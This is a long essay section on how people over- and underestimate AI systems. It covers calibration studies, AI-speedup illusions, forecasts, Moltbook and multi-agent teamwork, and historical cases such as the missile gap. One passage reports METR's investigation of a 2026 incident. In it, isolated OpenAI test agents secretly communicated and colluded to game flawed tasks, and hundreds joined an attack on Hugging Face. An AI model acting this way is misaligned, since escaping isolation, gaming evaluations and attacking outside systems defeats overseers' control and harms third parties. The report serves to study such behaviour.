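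The other participants saw the real scores after every set. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI system's accuracy on each topic to that of the people it was compared with, so participants had no good reason to rate it higher. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. The difference was about 0.2 for the less accurate systems.

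Participants also expected an AI system's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When one of the weaker AI systems did worse than they had thought, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

The original result is milder than the later description of it. Participants' estimates fitted a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic better than one with a single ability, so participants had noticed some strengths and weaknesses but underestimated the differences. Kelly and colleagues also chose a language model separately for each topic to get the matching scores, so a participant may have been judging several models presented as one system. Participants who assumed that a single system's abilities would be related were misled here, but the same assumption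 might work better with a real chatbot.

People don't judge an AI system entirely as they would another person, either. In the group that never saw the real scores, participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to have done badly too. Participants' estimates for the AI system depended much less on how they thought they had done.

### Reading fluency and confidence

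Someone who talks smoothly about contract law has probably studied it. A language model can write just as smoothly when its answer is wrong, but readers may still respond as if someone who understood the subject had written it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this response "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

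What people hear about language models affects how much of a mind they see in them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The people who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The researchers got the same result with 604 people nine months later. However, people who think a chatbot has intentions can still doubt its ability to do a particular task, such as arithmetic.

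Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured beliefs about accuracy more directly. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and usually its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer, which users don't normally see.

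On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the model's internal confidence is higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher rating only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

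Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

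The experiment may exaggerate how overconfident people are in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of the models' internal confidence, which meant including many hard ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who were used to a chatbot that was usually right would have looked overconfident. But that wouldn't explain why longer explanations made people more confident. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they gave a different answer, they were right slightly less often than the model had been.

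One remedy would be to ask the model for a confidence estimate, but the estimate it gives can differ from its internal confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks before trying them. Every model's predictions were too optimistic on average, although most were better than chance at separating the tasks the model could do from those it couldn't.

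In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine jobs in a row, chosen so that it could do about half of them. The model could accept or decline each job, and it gained a dollar for a success and lost one for a failure. All the models predicted success more than half the time, even when they could see their earlier failures. But some, including several of Anthropic's Claude models, started declining more jobs and so made more money.

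*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, meaning they are right less often than their confidence implies. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who accepts a model's stated confidence will therefore tend to trust it too much on the tasks where it fails most often.

People can also explain a failure away. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people recruited from a university use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's web browser. When it didn't find what they wanted, participants often blamed themselves for writing a poor request. Someone who blames their own wording has no reason to think less of the system. They may be right, because wording does affect what a language model produces, but if they always blame their wording, they will never find out what the system can't do. Participants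 also trusted answers more when they came with citations, but didn't feel they needed to check them.

### Enthusiasm is not the same as a high opinion

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, but found no evidence that they overestimated it. Its seven studies included a comparison of 27 countries and a study of students' willingness to use AI for their assignments. Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more willing to use it. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

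People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it was less capable and feared it more. Tully and colleagues attributed this willingness to awe, arguing that an AI system that writes a poem or judges a joke seems more magical to someone who doesn't know how it works. When the researchers described tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were more willing to use AI.

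These studies measured people's knowledge but didn't change it, so something else about the people who knew less could explain part of the difference. The results still show that we can't infer how capable someone thinks AI is from how much they want to use it. We also can't tell from them who was right about its abilities. The people who knew more may have rated AI's abilities higher because they judged them more accurately.

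### From one system to all of them

People generalise between systems as well as between tasks. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in public services. When people learned that one algorithm had failed, they expected another to fail too. They generalised less from one person's failure to another person. The researchers' explanation was that people see AI systems as more similar to each other than humans are.

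Moral judgements of one AI can also spread to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis described an assistant that behaved immorally. In their first experiment, with 720 people, one chatbot's misbehaviour lowered participants' opinion of all chatbots about as much as one human assistant's misbehaviour lowered their opinion of all human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. One AI's bad behaviour still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but one human's bad behaviour no longer affected their opinion of humans.

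When people treat separate AI systems as one, a failure by one system lowers their opinion of the others. Someone who reads about a faulty benefits algorithm, for example, may underrate a reliable program for reading X-rays. Neither paper provides much evidence on whether successes spread as easily, such as whether one chatbot's good result in a mathematics competition makes people trust a different company's chatbot with their taxes.

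Generalising from one AI product to another is sometimes correct. Seymour and colleagues point out that companies put a small number of models into many products under different names. Copilot, for instance, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of their study. Two products built on the same model may well share a fault, so a user who has found an error in one has good reason to check the other. But users often can't tell from a product's name which model it runs on.

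### Expecting AI to save more time than it does

People can be right that an AI system can do a task but wrong about how much it will help. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared how long people expected short tasks to take with how long the tasks took. People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds on average. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks, with a standard error of 12, and no measurable time on easy ones. They thought AI would speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but that help from another participant would speed up only five.

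*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also use AI for easy tasks more often than they expect to. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. Asking AI may have taken less effort than thinking of a word, even if it was no faster.

Professionals made a similar mistake about their own work. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked economists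 and machine learning researchers to forecast the result, and they predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, because the programmers in its study knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and were using tools from early 2025. Even after finishing the work, the programmers still misjudged how AI had affected their speed, so a survey that asks employees how much time AI saves them is weak evidence of how much it actually saves.

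METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI may have saved the most time on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but couldn't say by how much.

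### Expecting too little progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about several tests of AI, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance on average and the AI experts 8.6%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025.

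The institute found the same pattern on three other tests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that, across all four, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Four tests are better evidence about the forecasters than one, but these were not independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise scores on all of them. In 2026, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

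Knowing how a language model works can contribute to this error. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, discusses the idea that these systems are "just autocomplete". Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, but a finished product may also search the web, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. People can underrate the product by judging it only by the model's initial training, or overrate it by judging it by its prose. Lin doesn't measure how many people think this way, so we can't tell how much this reasoning contributed to the experts' forecasts.

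The METR trial and the institute's forecasts are consistent. METR's forecasters were predicting how much time existing tools would save on real work, while the institute's were mostly predicting how well future systems would do on tests. A system can pass a very hard test and still be slow to use on a large program that its user already knows very well. The same person may well overestimate how useful AI is today and underestimate how quickly it will improve.

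Whether people expect too much or too little of AI therefore depends on the task, when they are asked and who is judging. Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. In early 2023, participants in Kelly and colleagues' experiment thought that an AI system would beat them at trivia by three questions in 12. They were overestimating the systems they were shown, but the same guess about a model from 2026 might be too low. Someone who watched Llama-2 fail a simple puzzle about footballers, and has avoided giving chatbots such puzzles since, may be underestimating newer models.

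## Taking many AI agents for one actor

Someone who loses faith in every chatbot after one bad answer is treating separate AI systems as one, and people can make the same mistake with many AI agents running at the same time. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or writing and running code. Several agents that run at once and can affect or message one another make up a multi-agent system, and the press often calls a large one a swarm. A thousand agents may hardly ever respond to one another, though, unlike bees in a swarm, which fly together.

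### Robots that look like a unit

The first studies of how people see groups of machines used robots. *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017) compared how people in the United States and Japan reacted to single robots, diverse groups, and groups high in entitativity, which looked and acted like a unit. Participants viewed the unified groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than diverse groups. They attributed more mind to diverse groups than to single robots and were more willing to interact with the groups. The results were similar in both countries and suggest that uniformity bothered people more than the number of robots did.

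Robots can also be more appealing when they seem united. Fraune, Oisted and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of robot-human versus robot-robot behavior and entitativity on anthropomorphism*, showed videos of robots to 630 people and had another 71 sort boxes in a team with two robots. In these cooperative settings, people who saw the robots as more cohesive responded to them more positively. This makes sense if people care which side the robots are on, since a close-knit group is a more useful ally and a more dangerous opponent.

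Small cues can make several robots seem like one. In *You Had Me at Hello*, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues (2022) showed 166 people short animations of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk. People rated the group's unity from 0 to 100. The average was 54 when each robot had its own name and voice, and 80 when all three shared a name and voice. Robots that spoke in unison scored 84, and robots that took turns scored 69. Some participants concluded that a single mind controlled all three robots. One wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units".

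These participants couldn't be wrong, because the robots were only drawings, but they could be wrong about real robots. A designer can give three names and voices to three bodies that one program controls, or give a single name to three programs that work independently. Agents built on the same language model also tend to write alike, but a reader can learn little from that about whether they are working together.

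### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a private language. Screenshots spread quickly (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, said it was among the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" things he had seen.

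People did much of this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media reported that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

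Li tried to estimate how many accounts were acting on their own. Most agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which makes them check the site on a schedule, so an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

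These percentages are rough, because an agent might post irregularly when its owner's laptop goes to sleep. Li found no link between irregular timing and two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the owner's profile, so the method depends on a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li reports in one place that the irregular accounts returned first and in another that the regular ones did.

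The evidence about four very busy accounts is stronger. They produced about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person probably controlled all four, although their comments varied more in content than an ordinary account's. An observer would have been right that the accounts were coordinated, but wrong to think that AI agents had organised themselves.

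People also influenced agents without posting for them. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. If an owner told an agent to behave like a prophet and then left it alone for a month, Li's method might classify the agent as autonomous, even though the religion was its owner's idea.

Moltbook's agents behaved alike partly because the site gave them the same instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents fetched the same instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and followed it step by step. When Moltbook introduced strict rules, such as limits on posting, the agents' behaviour changed at once. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the agents' checklist. Some of what looked like a shared culture also came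 from Moltbook's files. For instance, many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase that Li found in the site's instructions.

The agents seldom conversed. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions they had started, and that in 85.6% of discussions no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The comparison is loose because the 22% refers to mutual follows on Twitter, not exchanges of comments. Li found a reciprocity rate of 1.09% in a smaller sample.

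The pattern lasted after the early excitement passed. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook up to 31 July with a similar period on Reddit in 2008, when users had just become able to create communities. About 25% of active Moltbook accounts ever wrote a comment, compared with 41% on Reddit. Moltbook agents often commented on posts by others who never responded, while Reddit users had more two-way exchanges. Reddit in 2008 was a different kind of site in a different period, and the researchers couldn't see which models or instructions most agents used.

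The agents also responded to one another, so it would be a mistake to treat them as puppets. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. They objected when others broke a community's norms, and hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict later. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity on Moltbook shared many statistical regularities with activity in human communities. But none of these findings suggests a common plan, because a crowd can produce regular patterns without working towards anything together.

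Screenshots also gave people a poor idea of what agents usually posted. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), 64.1% of the posts related to cryptocurrency. Few newspapers would have covered those posts, so readers who knew Moltbook only from the news would have thought its agents posted about religion and revolution much more often than they did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents did coordinate on a large scale, and at least one expert initially underestimated them. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

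OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and meant each one to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents took part in the exchange. Anyone who speaks of "OpenAI's agents" as a single actor is therefore including a large majority that METR did not find on the message board.

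The agents that communicated had a reason to cooperate. A flaw in the test made many of their tasks impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. At first they mostly asked one another questions. Over the next few days, dozens and then hundreds joined larger projects, and one of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face.

One agent became a key coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, nine had received work that started with this coordinator, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Agents also used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage their joint work. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail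 their own tasks, to get information for the rest.

These agents had problems common in large organisations. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents that arrived late had to learn what the others had already done. The agents also credited their evaluator with a check that, as far as METR could tell, it did not perform. METR still concluded that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

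Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later described how wrong her first impression had been. She had known that several models were involved, but assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that one agent had started some helpers, or that the test was designed for groups. When she saw reports that agents were leaving notes for each other, she thought they might be garbled accounts of something more ordinary. She was also surprised by how willingly agents helped one another when it did nothing for their own tasks.

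Cotra's initial guesses were reasonable. OpenAI had meant the agents to be separate, and earlier cases of cheating on tests had mostly involved single agents. An observer who had learned to distrust talk of swarms, perhaps from following Moltbook, would probably have made the same mistake. Cotra changed her mind because she had access to the messages and to records of the agents' work, which outsiders did not have.

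People have since described the agents as a "hivemind" and as a "tribe". A hivemind is one mind spread over many bodies, like the one some of Bejarano's participants saw in the three robots. Members of a tribe are separate individuals who share loyalties and help one another. "Hivemind" fits the agents' readiness to sacrifice their own scores and the fact that many were copies of the same models. But agents that shared a mind wouldn't need to send one another messages, and these agents had to ask for information, persuade others to take risks and sort out who was doing what. "Tribe" fits that behavior better, though it suggests a long common history, and these agents had known of one another for a few days at most.

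*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The Hugging Face agents had a similar goal but different knowledge, which suggests many agents rather than one. But as the paper points out, we usually have to infer an AI system's beliefs and desires from its behaviour, so the count can depend on how the observer interprets it.

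METR had unusually good but incomplete evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also know that some communication is missing from their data. These problems make the finer details uncertain, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that hundreds of agents worked together.

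### How well agents work in teams

Until then, agent teams had looked rather weak in most tests. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of teams working on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some came from poor design, as when an agent didn't know when to stop. In others, agents ignored or withheld information, or didn't check the result properly. In one case, an agent knew that an app required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent in charge, which kept trying to log in with an email address.

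Heath and Staudenmayer described this kind of integration failure in human organisations. But a list of failures can't show whether teams do better or worse than single agents. *CooperBench* (2026) tested this with more than 600 programming tasks. Two agents each added a different feature to the same program while exchanging messages, and the researchers then combined their work. Pairs using OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. The paired agents sent many messages, often vague or late, and sometimes broke promises to their partners.

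Process loss was greater here than in the Lego experiments, where larger teams used more labour but still finished sooner. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs, because the single agent could see all its own work and did not have to wait for a partner. Most people would not assign two programmers to a job that one could easily do.

Whether a team of agents helps depends on how easily the work divides. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

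In *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents did well while there were many small problems to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which was one large task, they all kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by changing the set-up so that they could work on different files. The finished compiler, about 100,000 lines of code, could build a working version of Linux, but the agents had needed a human to notice why they were stuck.

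The Hugging Face attack, which involved newer models, is a reason not to rely too much on these results. The attack also differed from *CooperBench*, where both agents' work had to succeed and fit together. The agents in July could try many approaches, and the group could benefit if only one worked. People underestimate the chance of at least one success in many attempts, as Bar-Hillel's bets showed, so a low success rate for pairs can make a large group look less capable than it is. But we know about these 1,200 agents because they achieved something. We can't say how often agents organise themselves this well without knowing how many groups start to communicate and achieve nothing. Even these agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and they used it far less.

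### Does intelligence make a system more coherent?

Observers may expect a more intelligent system to pursue its aims more consistently, whether it is one agent or thousands. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea with an informal survey, described in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He asked some people he knew to rank AI systems, animals, people and institutions by intelligence, and others to rank the same list by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals could explain what each one did. Entities that ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence.

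The survey was small, and it measured opinions rather than coherence itself. Judges know far more about the conflicting aims of a university than about those of an ant, which may make the ant look more consistent. More intelligent entities also do more kinds of things, so observers have more chances to notice contradictions. The result goes against the tendency Jervis described. People may remember that a large institution is incoherent when asked about its coherence directly, but forget this when explaining one of its actions.

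*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues including Sohl-Dickstein, then measured the behaviour of AI models. The researchers gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so a model that always makes the same mistake scores 0 and one whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

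Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned, even across attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on hard ones. The researchers concluded that very capable AI systems might fail in unpredictable ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

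This measure of incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.5, of which 0.2 is variance, and a larger model has a total error of 0.1, of which 0.08 is variance. The larger model's answers vary less than half as much, but its incoherence is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the small model, because its bias is only 0.02 instead of 0.3. A model that gives inconsistent answers to science questions might also pursue a goal quite steadily, for example by trying one approach after another until something works.

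The experiments mostly tested models working alone. When the researchers combined several attempts at a question, incoherence fell because some of the inconsistent errors cancelled out. A group of agents that can compare results may therefore behave more consistently than any of its members, even if nobody has given the group a plan. Combining attempts helps less when they share the same mistake.

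## From perceived competence to perceived danger

People fear a capable actor only if they think it might act against them. Belief in competence makes an enemy seem more dangerous, a protector more reassuring and a tool safer to leave unsupervised. Someone who overestimates the competence of all three will worry too much about the enemy and too little about whatever the protector and the tool are supposed to take care of.

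The perceived danger from an enemy is roughly the chance that it will attack multiplied by the chance that the attack will succeed. Suppose an analyst thinks a hostile state has a 10% chance of attacking and a 20% chance of succeeding if it does, so the danger is 2%. If news of better weapons raises the chance of success to 40%, the danger doubles to 4%. But the analyst may also think that nobody builds such weapons without meaning to use them, and so raise the chance of an attack to 20%. The danger is then 8%, four times the original figure, because the analyst has used the same news to raise both estimates.

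### Reading an enemy's aims from its weapons

News that a state is buying weapons can reasonably be treated as evidence of both its strength and its aims. Weapons are expensive, so a state that buys them probably expects to need them, but a state that fears an attack buys them too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses more than 30,000 documents to examine how British officials inferred the aims of Nazi Germany, and how American officials inferred those of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's weapons. Political leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and their impressions of people they had met.

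Yarhi-Milo explains the difference partly by what each group knows best. Intelligence services spend much of their effort counting weapons, so they use those counts to judge what the other side wants. A leader who has met an adversary remembers the meeting far more vividly than missile numbers. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances, and meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's view of Soviet aims. Other officials hardly changed their minds. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

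Inferring an enemy's intentions from its capabilities can also make it seem less dangerous. Before the Second World War, the British chiefs of staff reasoned that Germany would not risk a war with Britain until its forces were ready, which in April 1938 they did not expect before January 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin, who also reasoned from readiness, said that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939. He was nearly right, so the chiefs' mistake may have come more from their estimate of German readiness than from their method. They also seldom discussed Germany's aims, which were the Foreign Office's responsibility to assess.

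Yarhi-Milo points out circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces to infer Soviet intentions. She does not try to settle who judged the adversary's intentions correctly.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of overrating an enemy's arsenal began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Within weeks it launched the first satellite. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap". In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

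The projections below, which the agencies approved in February 1960, come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history. Analysts worked out the actual numbers later.

| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Projected by most agencies | Projected by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

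By then, most agencies had stopped assuming that the Soviets were building missiles as fast as they could. A panel of advisers had expected 20 to 30 test flights between November 1958 and July 1959 but counted only 15 by August, and concluded the pace was "deliberate". The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no missile gap, because the estimates now reflected what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, insisted that the agencies also had better evidence. But even without the worst-case assumption, the new projection for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

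The agencies disagreed over numbers partly because they disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. The Air Force's head of intelligence thought they wanted decisive superiority over the United States, while most of his colleagues thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain. An August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, set out three possible building programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy thought the smallest was closest to the truth, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the largest. Even the smallest figure was more than twice the actual number. Direct evidence was insufficient, as the estimate acknowledged, so it relied partly on general ideas about Soviet strategy.

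In September 1961, after new evidence identified several missile sites, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet ICBM strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. One of its reasons, recorded in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". The Air Force was inferring capability from intention, the reverse of the usual inference. This reasoning fails when a weak state bluffs, and the same estimate noted that the Soviet Union had tried hard to create an impression of great ICBM strength through propaganda.

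The Soviets had decided, probably in 1958, to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but very cumbersome, and to develop a smaller missile. American analysts did not know this, and a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) explains that successful tests gave little sign that the Soviets might have trouble producing and deploying the first ICBM in quantity. Each missile needed a launch site with a rail link, fuel storage and trained crews, and the analysts may have given too little thought to these requirements, as people do when they overlook coordination. The paper also says that intelligence officers would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them.

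During the missile gap, American analysts overestimated the Soviet ICBM force but were about right on the missiles that threatened Europe. In August 1960 they expected about 250 medium-range launchers by mid-1961, and the corrected estimate a year later put the number at 250 to 300. British analysts, who had very similar raw intelligence, judged the ICBMs more accurately than the Americans but did worse on medium-range missiles. The two countries' analysts began with different assumptions, and neither set led to accurate estimates for both types of missile.

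The Americans then underestimated the Soviet missile force. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reports that estimates in the 1960s fell short of the true number of ICBM launchers by about as much as earlier ones had exceeded it, although the later error was a smaller share of a much larger force. The analysts had not realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Their forecasts were more accurate when they had good evidence and covered a short period. The September 1961 estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure.

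### Trusting a protector

People who overrate an institution that is supposed to protect them will probably see too little danger. Participants in the failure gap studies greatly underestimated how many weapons airport screeners miss, so they would also have underestimated the chance that a passenger could board with a gun.

Trust seems to matter most when people know little about a danger. In *Perception of Hazards*, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people about 25 hazardous technologies and activities. For the hazards people knew little about, greater trust in those responsible went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For the hazards they knew well, the researchers found no significant relationship. People who can't inspect a nuclear power station themselves have to rely on those who can, which may explain the difference.

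Trust in regulators and perceived risk may be correlated because both depend on a person's general opinion of a technology, rather than because trust makes people feel safe. Some people may think genetically modified food is safe, and approve of the officials who allow it, because they like the idea of it. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared these explanations using British attitudes to such food and found more support for the one based on general opinion. If they are right, a campaign to increase trust in the regulator may do little to reduce people's fears.

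Trust can also do harm when an institution doesn't deserve it. Neal, Shockley and Schilke (2016), in *The “Dark Side” of Institutional Trust*, argue that people who trust an institution watch it less closely. In one experiment they describe, participants found confident advisers more credible than hesitant ones. When information about the advisers' mistakes was hard or expensive to get, participants made less effort to check how accurate the confident ones had been.

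Complicated language can have a similar effect. People who read a complex description of a proposed law reported less intention to vote on it and more trust in the agencies that had drafted it than people who read a simple version. This extends Shepherd and Kay's earlier finding about descriptions of the economy. Neal and colleagues suggest that officials might use such language deliberately, but they don't show how often this happens.

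The same symbols of authority can make an institution look like a protector to some people and a threat to others. Neal and colleagues describe an experiment in which pictures of robes, gavels and a temple-like courthouse made people who already supported the US Supreme Court more willing to accept decisions they disliked. The pictures tended to make people who did not support the court less willing to accept such decisions.

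Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, shows how trust in a protector can extend to someone it is supposed to watch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received several detailed complaints about Madoff and examined his business, but did not discover the fraud. Its inspector general later found that Madoff had cited these examinations to reassure hesitant investors. The investors correctly believed that the SEC had examined him, but they overestimated how thorough it had been. They might have been more inclined to ask their own questions if they had trusted the SEC less.

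### Leaving a tool unchecked

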